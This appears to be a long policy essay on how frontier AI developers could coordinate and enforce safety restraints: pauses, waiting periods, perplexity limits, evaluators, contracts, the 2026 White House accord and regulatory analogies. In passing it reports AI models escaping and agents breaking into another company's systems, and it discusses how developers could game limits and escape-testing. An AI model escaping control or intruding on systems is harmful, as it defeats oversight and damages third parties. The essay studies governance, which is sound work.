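Twenty companies on three continents probably signed the Seoul commitments because these required little beyond what the companies were already prepared to do. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom define the depth of an agreement as how far it moves members from what they would have done without it. They warn that good compliance may only mean that the agreement is shallow. A deeper agreement gives members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

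A deeper agreement also tends to lose members. Suppose each of the five developers would test for two weeks anyway, and A would accept a common minimum of up to 10 weeks, B up to 7, C up to 6, D up to 4 and E up to 3.

| Common minimum (weeks) | Members | Extra weeks of testing in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A to E | 0 |
| 3 | A to E | 5 |
| 4 | A to D | 8 |
| 6 | A to C | 12 |
| 7 | A and B | 10 |
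| 10 | A | 8 |

All five developers would sign and fully comply with a two-week minimum, but it would not change what any of them does. A six-week minimum would add the most testing but leave out D and E, whose models may need it most. If each developer accepted its own limit, all five could join and would add 20 weeks of testing in total. Setting different duties for different members weakens the trade-off, but A may not want to test for ten weeks while E tests for three, and A's limit could fall once it learned E's.

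The usual reply is that an agreement can start shallow and deepen later. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms of control, such as referees and stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began with one party adopting a single rule without waiting for the rest. Banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks and only later became law. A shallow start therefore need not prevent a strong institution. But the fifty cases are all mechanisms that lasted, which excludes shallow agreements that stayed shallow or disappeared, so we cannot tell from them how often agreements deepen.

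It can also be slow. The Basel Committee introduced peer review only after 38 years and a financial crisis, and developers who expect critical capabilities within months may not have that long. Promises can also become shallower, as Anthropic's missing cyber threshold shows. If A to E start with a three-week minimum, they could at least write later increases into the initial agreement, so that E would have to leave openly to avoid them.

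### A model that builds its successor

A model that a developer uses internally and never sells may affect other members as much as a released one, even though its use looks like a clear case for reserved autonomy. Suppose D's staff use such a model to write code, run experiments and design the next model. D has no customers to protect, and how a company organises its research is normally its own business. But if the model doubles the speed of D's research, A, B, C and E have to use their own models in the same way or fall behind, and everybody has less time for safety work. D's model could also escape, as OpenAI's unreleased model did. Outsiders are much less likely to notice these spillovers than those from a release.

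Provisions that give members discretion work badly here. A minimum period of testing before release would not apply if D does not release the model. Under a comply-or-explain rule, D would write a vague explanation, because a frank one would reveal its research plans. An opt-out for internal use would exempt the models that most affect the race.

METR's comparison of twelve developers' frameworks lists automated AI research among the risks in six: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its framework's "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

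Anterola and colleagues would base a common rule on a measure of the pace of AI progress, checking whether each new model breaks the past trend. D could choose its research freely as long as the pace stayed near the trend. But the measure reacts only after progress has accelerated. If all five developers speed up together and the council keeps updating the trend, each new model may appear to follow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. D could do this without revealing its methods, though it would also have an incentive to count very light checks as checking time.

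The council could probably protect the other four by requiring the common tests before a developer uses a model widely in its own research, as well as before release. This power is fairly narrow, and D would keep control of its aims, methods and staff. But D would have to let somebody see what may be its most valuable secret, and its competitors sit on the council. D is more likely to accept the rule if the reports go to outside evaluators, who tell the council only whether the model has passed.

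## Triggers and verification

If D's model fails one of the common tests, the five developers need to know whether only D must stop or all of them, what they must stop doing, who will check, and when they may start again. An agreement to restrain development has to settle these points in advance. The condition that obliges members to act is the *trigger*, and *verification* means that others check whether a member has done what it promised. The terms for restarting matter as much as the trigger, because if a pause lasts until the council agrees by consensus to lift it, any one developer can prolong it indefinitely.

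### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme that covers most of these points. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model shows one, it fails the test, and its developer pauses some research and development. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The process repeats each time a model fails.

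Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each company made promises only about its own models. Alaga and Schuett's wider pause makes sense because developers train models in similar ways, so if B's model has learned to break into computer networks, C's next model may well do so too. If C also has to stop, it is less able to overtake B while B repairs its model, so B has less reason to hide the failure. But the pause doesn't affect all developers equally. If E is a year behind and none of its models is close to having the dangerous ability, E can keep working and catch up. E might therefore welcome frequent pauses, while A, the leader, would want "related work" to include as much of E's research as possible.

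Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. If pausing is voluntary, only public pressure makes the others stop. B could adopt this version immediately without asking anyone, but it could also hide a failed test, and C could ignore B's announcement. Under a formal agreement, the developers promise to pause on stated conditions. C then has a clear duty to pause, but each company may still be judging its own test results, and competition law may forbid rivals from making such a promise.

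With a shared auditor, one organisation evaluates every member's models, and all members pause if any model fails. The auditor learns of a failure directly, and A can trust B's result as much as its own. However, if the auditor's test misses a danger, it misses it for all five developers. The last version is a legal duty to run the tests and to pause. It also binds companies that would never have joined an agreement, but only where the law applies, and lawmakers may take years to update a test. Of the versions that developers can set up themselves, the shared auditor looks strongest, because the other two can leave companies to report their own failures.

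### The Anthropic Institute's conditions

In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute, the Anthropic Institute, set out what a credible pause in AI development would require. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), several well-resourced frontier laboratories would have to agree to it, with rules on what triggers and lifts the pause and who oversees it. Developers would also have to be able to verify that others around the world had stopped or slowed, a requirement that Sloan (2026) quotes in *The architecture of a pause*.

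Lawfare quotes Anthropic as expecting that, once such verification existed, it would slow or temporarily halt its work if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast rather than a promise, and it does not specify which companies count as near the frontier. Even if A to E all made the same statement, it would not be enough to start a pause, because they could honour it either by all pausing or by all carrying on. They would need a common start date, or a trigger that applies to everyone at once.

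A commentary from the National University of Singapore criticizes Anthropic for naming the questions a pause must answer without answering any of them. It argues that a pause without conditions for resuming only defers the problem. The criticism is fair, although the Institute promised to research the missing systems with others.

Anthropic pointed to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under the 1987 treaty. This shows that bitter rivals can accept inspection, but AI training is harder to verify than the number of missiles, because the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next. NUS notes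 that Anthropic acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that neither companies nor states would want to expose their most advanced technology to inspection, and that nobody could enforce a pause against a powerful government even after catching it cheating. It adds that an effective pause would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. These objections are strongest against a global moratorium. Five companies under one government could accept inspection of their own data centres without anyone monitoring the world's computers, but their pause would not cover developers elsewhere.

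### A wait before a model helps to build the next

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a restraint that does not depend on a failed test. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would start by experimenting with a delay. After training each model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make future models more capable.

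Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the essay, the wait would initially last 60 to 90 days, and an authorised regulator could extend it. The rule would cover frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones.

The trigger here is the end of training, and the restraint expires after a fixed number of days, so there is less to dispute than with a test score. D could still get around it by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and saying that none was a significant advance. It could also use an unfinished copy of a model in its research while training continues, unless the rule covers unfinished copies.

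The wait may also gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September to gain a year or two. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model, but the delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, waits of that length add up to only twelve weeks.

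The wait may be more useful as time to examine a model before it contributes to the next one. The regulator's power to extend the wait is essential for this, because otherwise D could start using the model on day 61 whatever the examiners had found. Anthropic's own period may also lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Competitors could not have verified the delay from outside, since postponing an unannounced model looks the same as an ordinary schedule change.

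### OpenAI's perplexity limit and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI proposed a different restraint, a ceiling on how capable models may become. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they do this. If a model gives the correct words in a text of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

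loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. (In practice models predict pieces of words, which does not change the idea.)

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. He began by publishing OpenAI's own measurements, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using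 computing power more efficiently. A perplexity limit accounts for better pretraining methods, because they lower perplexity and so bring a model closer to the limit, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations goes out of date as methods improve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the post, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5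 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this worry and note that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2, and so a perplexity of 7.4. Its developer removes every word containing a Z from the training text, and the loss on those words rises from 2 to 20. If one word in a hundred on the common test contains a Z, the average loss rises to 2.18 and perplexity to 8.8, so the model looks markedly weaker even though it is probably just as good at hacking.

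Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also objects that laboratories could use the time gained by a limit to find better training methods.

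The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. As Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, is hard to compare between companies and isn't tied to tests that developers can act on. He also admitted that nobody knows how low it can go. He always meant his limits to include "other measurements", and Kaplan names some: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Letting any one of these trigger a restraint would be sensible, because a developer would then have to manipulate all of them to avoid it.

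The proposals differ more in what ends the restraint. Under OpenAI's, a ceiling stays in place until monitoring reaches a milestone, which could take years if the science goes badly. Under Amodei's, every model may proceed after a set number of days unless a regulator intervenes. A ceiling therefore offers more protection, but somebody has to define the milestone and judge when developers have reached it, and a developer that is losing money will press for an easy one. Larsen and colleagues examine a simple ceiling, a promise to train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

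### What outsiders and insiders can check

What A can learn about B's compliance depends on what B has promised to stop.

| Activity | What outsiders can see | What someone inside can see |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | New data centres, electricity use and large chip orders, but not the purpose of the work | Which projects use the chips, and for how long |
| Training runs | Very little before release | When a run starts, how large it is and whether it stops |
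| Releases | The date and the product, which anyone can test | Whether the product is the model that evaluators tested |
| Internal use | Almost nothing, unless something leaks or escapes | Who uses the model, and for what |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to delay a release, but it is nearly impossible for them to check a promise not to use a new model in research. Amodei's waiting period restricts research use, so it needs inspectors inside the company.

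Even inspectors with full records need a definition of what they are looking for. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) considers a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The definition should cover work whose reduction would slow progress substantially, even when companies redescribe their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project. Suppose company A spends 60% of its computing power on such work and must reduce this to 30%. If it can relabel a project that uses 15% as safety research, it achieves half of the required cut on paper without changing its work.

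Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would prevent this, but it would also restrict real safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some narrow safety and product work, and otherwise to count too much rather than too little. They ignore activities that use little computing power, which keeps the inspectors' task manageable, though a small experiment can occasionally lead to a large advance.

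### Embedded evaluators and supervisors

Embedded evaluators can see what is in the right-hand column of the table because they can read training records, attend meetings and talk to the engineers. If D's staff used a new model in their research on the third day of a 14-day wait, an embedded evaluator might notice, but an outside auditor who visited twice a year would probably miss it. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

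Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this access is not enough. By their definition, people have control only if they can notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo the results, and if they would lose something by failing to act. An embedded evaluator can do the first two, but D can continue if it disagrees with a warning.

In Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, a supervisor needs the authority to stop the work. A supervisor also has to be independent of the company, neither paid by it nor answerable to it, even when working in its building. The council could come closer to this independence by collecting a fee from all five developers and assigning the evaluators itself, although the money would still come from the industry.

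They also want proof that the stop works, either from actual use or from a test under independent observation. D's supervisor could order a drill in which engineers halt a low-value training run, and publish how long it took. A drill might reveal, for example, that nobody on duty at night has permission to carry out the order.

A supervisor who is penalized only for failing to stop a dangerous model will stop too many safe ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly guard against this by asking reviewers to judge decisions by what was known at the time, so that a record of good reasons protects someone whose decision turned out badly. The same review should cover mistaken stops. Otherwise, a developer that loses weeks of computing time to a poorly justified order would have nowhere to complain and would be less willing to accept a supervisor.

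Few developers are likely to grant such authority soon. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to start by publishing who can currently stop a training run or a release, a step it can take without waiting for rivals. A contract could later give that power to an outsider, and a law could make the arrangement permanent.

### Time to build and time to check

Supervisors also need time. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people may lose the ability to check AI that AI has built: the systems may be too complex to understand, or developers may build them faster than anyone can examine them. The group treats the speed as a choice, because checking takes time that developers do not leave when they race. It therefore wants developers to publish their building and checking times, which it calls the two clocks.

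Suppose a full check takes 60 days. If D finishes a new model every 120 days, the evaluators have time to spare. If AI assistance cuts the interval to 30 days, D builds six models in 180 days while one team of evaluators checks three. Hiring a second team would clear the backlog, but each check would still take 60 days. By the time the evaluators found a flaw in one model, D would have built two successors, perhaps with the flawed model's help.

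The council could turn the clocks into a trigger by forbidding a developer to start a new model whenever checking takes longer than building. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading at a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues value this approach because people write the rule while they are calm. The evaluators, rather than D, would have to decide what a full check includes. The council could also use the clocks to choose the length of Amodei's wait. With a 60-day check, a 14-day wait lets a model work on its successor for 46 days before the results are in.

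### When B fails a cyber test

Suppose companies A to E have agreed to pause together and have hired independent evaluators. Every new model attempts 20 hacking tasks, and the pause is triggered if a model completes 10 or more. B's new model completes 12. The evaluators notify B and the council the same day. B must stop training and using the model, and the other companies must do the same within three days with any model of similar ability. Evaluators at each company confirm from its computing records that it has stopped.

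The first weak point is the period before the test. B may have tried similar tasks privately, predicted the result and delayed handing over the model. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the test, counted from a date the evaluators can see in B's records, and prevent B from using the model before the test.

Secrecy also makes the notice hard to write. If it says only that a model failed a cyber test, A does not know which of its own projects to stop. If it explains how B trained the model, rivals learn a valuable method. The evaluators can avoid this by giving every comparable model at A, C, D and E the same tasks and stopping those that complete 10 or more, so that A does not need to know B's methods. But until the evaluators have tested its models, A might reasonably ask to continue, and a week's exemption for each developer could use up much of a short pause.

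B may dispute the score as bad luck, and with only 20 tasks it could be right. If the tasks are independent, a model that succeeds at 40% of such tasks in the long run will still complete 10 or more in 24% of tests. A model that succeeds at 60% will complete fewer than 10 in 13% of them. If B may take the test five times and count its lowest score, this more dangerous model will avoid the pause about half the time. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, the two error rates on a single test fall to about 3% and 2%. The council should fix the number of tasks and retests before anyone knows whose model will fail, and keep the pause in force while a technical panel hears B's appeal.

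Suppose the panel upholds the result, but C quietly continues a training run, calling it a product update. C gains three weeks on the others before its evaluators notice. Slower detection makes such a breach more tempting. Inspectors can be slow even when acting in good faith, since even OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand their own agents' traffic. Automatic alerts for any large new run would catch C sooner than a monthly reading of its records.

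B meanwhile adds filters that refuse requests for help with hacking, and limits the most powerful version to vetted customers. The product now completes 2 of the 20 tasks. This result may justify a release, provided the evaluators have spent some time trying to get past the filters. It does not justify unrestricted use inside B, where engineers can switch the filters off, as OpenAI did in its tests. For internal use, the evaluators should instead check that the model cannot get out of its test environment or reach the systems that monitor it. The agreement needs separate conditions for restarting internal use and for release.

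Each developer could restart when its own model meets the conditions, or all could wait until every model does. Waiting keeps any one company from gaining a lead, but it lets a struggling developer delay the rest and gives the developer whose model failed little reason to fix it quickly. Restarting separately is probably better, especially if that developer has to share its safeguards with the others, so that it does not gain an advantage from having started repairs first.

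The evaluators need a deadline too, or they could prolong the pause by doing nothing. But if the pause ends automatically after 60 days, B can delay handing over its records until the time runs out. The 60 days should therefore count only while B is giving the evaluators the access they need.

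## What makes a promise binding on developers

Suppose B refuses to hand over its records after failing the cyber test, or resigns from the council. The legal form of B's promise determines what the other four can do. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest.

| Legal form | Who can enforce it | Remedy | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's statement | Nobody directly; regulators or investors if it misled people | Bad publicity, sometimes an order or damages | It publishes a different statement |
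| Joint declaration | As above, plus pressure from the other signatories | The others may stop keeping it too | It says so, or simply stops |
| Contract | The other parties, through a court or arbitrator | Damages or an order to perform | By giving the agreed notice, or by paying for the breach |
| Membership with expulsion | The association | Fines, suspension, expulsion | It resigns |
| Self-regulator backed by statute | The self-regulator, under a public agency | Exclusion from the business | It gives up the business |
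| Direct legal duty | Public authorities and courts | Fines and orders | It leaves the market that the law covers |

### Statements, contracts and laws

Anthropic committed to admit embedded evaluators, but nobody promised anything in return, so in general nobody could sue if Anthropic dropped the commitment. American law gives such one-sided commitments some force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. Investors can sue over false statements that affected the share price. Both routes require a statement specific enough to be false, such as "We test every model for four weeks." A statement like "we take safety seriously" is hardly specific enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies' public answers about control to include a named person, a date and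 a number that others can measure.

If a developer breaks a promise made in a joint declaration, the other signatories can reproach it or treat themselves as released from their own promises. An exchange of promises can be a contract, but courts ask whether the parties meant to be legally bound, and calling the document voluntary is good evidence that they did not.

A developer can enforce a contract in court or through arbitration, but may not recover much. Suppose five developers agree to a three-week pause, and one secretly trains through it and gains $60 million while the other four lose $5 million each in sales. If it pays them $20 million in damages, it is still $40 million ahead. The damages don't cover the added danger to the public, because the public is not a party to the contract. The five could agree on a larger sum in advance, but American courts refuse to enforce one that is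 out of proportion to the likely loss. An order to stop the training would be more useful than damages if it came in time, so the contract should name an arbitrator who can act within days. A promise between rivals to hold back may also be unenforceable under competition law.

An association's rules are usually a contract too, but the association can punish B by suspending or expelling it, without going to court. How much this hurts B depends on what it gets from membership.

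A legal duty binds developers whether or not they agreed to it, and it can make their own statements enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a developer can write a framework that demands little, and $1 million is a small sum to a company that spends billions on computing. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

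The table's order does not always match how much effect each item has. For example, B might fear expulsion from a council more than a law that nobody enforces, if B's customers demand the council's certificate.

### A chief executive's word

Many of the promises of 2026 came from chief executives, in essays and social media posts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board of directors in charge of the company and lets it replace the chief executive. A contract that the chief executive had authority to sign still binds the company after a change of leadership, but a pledge is only a policy, which a successor can drop, or the same chief executive can drop under pressure from the board.

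OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team shows how easily a developer can break a promise that nobody outside the company has a right to enforce. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. By May 2024 both leaders of the team had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received its share.

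A company can bind its future managers more tightly with a board resolution, which constrains the chief executive until the board repeals it. A charter clause is harder to remove because shareholders have to approve the change, but it adds little protection where the founders hold most of the votes. The council of A to E should at least ask each member's board to authorise the signature, so that no later chief executive can dismiss the agreement as a predecessor's personal view.

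### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into detailed criteria and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The 16 companies averaged 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The first seven companies to make the commitments averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero.

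These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that secures its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, even though there are good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything, because the study had no comparison group of similar companies that promised nothing. The gap between the two groups may also be partly due to the scope of the commitments, some of which covered only models more powerful than the best then available. Companies in the second group such as Adobe and Salesforce were not competing to build those.

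Later assessments also found large differences between companies. Only some of the Seoul signatories published the safety frameworks they had promised. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in which independent experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or worse. The index grades safety practice as a whole rather than particular promises, so its grades cannot be compared directly with the earlier percentages. Differences between companies are a bigger problem for a pause, which one careless member can defeat, than for incident reporting, where each extra participant helps.

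### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

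Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its terms, which carry the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They also have to keep the models from hacking into other systems.
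2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

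The accord is a joint declaration with unusually prominent signatories. Its terms set no penalty for a breach, and Mascellino notes that they create no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but it sets up no court or procedure for settling disputes.

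The duties also leave developers considerable discretion. Auditors are to assess whether the controls operate "as intended", so if E intends to do very little monitoring, an honest auditor can confirm that its controls meet that standard. The accord sets no minimum tests and no threshold for stopping, and it does not include the limit on the pace of development that Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier. He told reporters that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

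Each company also chooses its own auditor, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. Industrial plants there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it is unclear which of them produced these results. AI evaluations are also harder to repeat than chimney readings. Still, the signatories could adopt most of these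 changes without new legislation from Congress.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a move towards self-regulation but sees unanswered questions. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. It quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

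The administration has since added some supervision. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

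Deadlines help because anyone can ask on 1 January which of the six companies has an auditor. The White House can also apply pressure in ways the accord does not mention. It froze Anthropic's models with an export-control order in June, so a company may hesitate to break a promise made to the president in person. But this enforcement depends on what the administration wants at the time. It could overlook a breach by a company it likes, and the next president may take no interest in the accord.

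### The New York Clearing House

A private body can enforce strict rules without a law if its members badly need what it provides. New York's banks created such a body, the New York Clearing House, in 1853. Until then, each bank sent porters around the city to collect payment for cheques drawn on the others. With 52 banks, 1,326 pairs had accounts to settle. At the Clearing House, every bank brought its cheques to one room and paid or received a single balance for the day.

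Members relied on one another to pay, so they wanted to know which banks were sound. The Clearing House required regular financial statements, could examine a member's books, and could fine, suspend or expel a bank that broke the rules. In *The Joint Production of Confidence* (1987), the economists Gary Gorton and Donald Mullineaux argue that clearing houses became regulators in this way. An expelled bank lost a cheap way to settle its accounts, and its depositors learned that the banks that knew it best no longer trusted it.

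Members had even more reason to examine each other during panics, when the Clearing House issued certificates that banks could use among themselves in place of cash. All the members backed the certificates, so they would share the loss if a borrower failed. In October 1907, when depositors were withdrawing their money from the Mercantile National Bank, the Clearing House examined the bank and agreed to support it on the condition that the bank's president, the copper speculator F. Augustus Heinze, and its directors resign. No government agency took part in that decision, and the Federal Reserve did not open until 1914.

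The Clearing House had this power only over banks that wanted its service. In 1903 it told trust companies, bank-like firms that cleared their cheques through its members, to hold larger cash reserves. Most of them stopped using the Clearing House instead. In the panic of 1907, the worst runs were on trust companies, beginning with the Knickerbocker, and the Clearing House did not rescue them.

AI developers have no equivalent of the daily settlement of cheques. If the council expelled B today, B would lose a seat and perhaps a certificate, but could go on buying chips, training models and selling them. Expulsion would hurt if Nvidia sold its newest chips only to members, or if insurers refused to cover outsiders, though competition law might forbid such a boycott. SAFA's founders plan to certify auditors and write reporting rules, but a developer can stay in business without either. The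 trust companies' departure is also a reason not to make the rules strict before membership is worth much.

### How the law made FINRA strong

Congress gave American brokers the missing incentive in stages. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of brokers register with the SEC and write rules for their members. Joining was voluntary, but an association could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made it hard for outsiders to earn money selling new shares. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. Brokers could stay out until 1983, when Congress required nearly all who deal with the public to join. The association became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

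A broker generally cannot deal with the public without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion ends the business. FINRA's other penalties depend on the threat of expulsion. In 2011 a federal appeals court decided in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA has no right to sue for unpaid fines. Brokers who want to keep working pay them anyway, but those who have already left the industry can largely ignore them.

The law that gives FINRA its power also puts it under supervision. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and can change them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body would then be using government power unsupervised.

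An AI standards body would face the same tradeoff. If SAFA were purely private, it could expel B without asking any agency, but B could keep selling its models. If Congress made membership a condition of selling frontier models, expulsion would shut B out of the American market, and the courts would probably require that a public agency be able to block the expulsion before it took effect. That review would take time, so the law would need to let SAFA immediately order a short emergency suspension for a dangerous model, while expulsion could wait for the agency.

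### Private regulators under licence

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes several competing regulatory bodies that developers could choose to join, unlike FINRA, the single body that brokers have to join. A statute would let the government authorise and oversee these private regulators. A developer that opted in would have to satisfy its chosen regulator that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect it from tort claims (lawsuits by people who have been harmed) when the harm came from customers' misuse of its models.

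Ball prefers private bodies to a central regulator because he doubts that a government agency could adapt fast enough, and nobody yet knows which method of oversight works best. Different bodies could try different technical standards and compliance checks. They would regulate whole companies rather than particular models, since companies update their models almost weekly and thresholds defined for one kind of model have failed to cover the next kind. A private regulator could therefore examine D's internal models and research practices as well as its products. It could also pass safety information between developers, which is legally risky for rivals to do directly.

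The protection covers tort claims but not, for example, claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. It also covers only misuse by customers. No customer was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the protection would not have stopped Hugging Face from suing.

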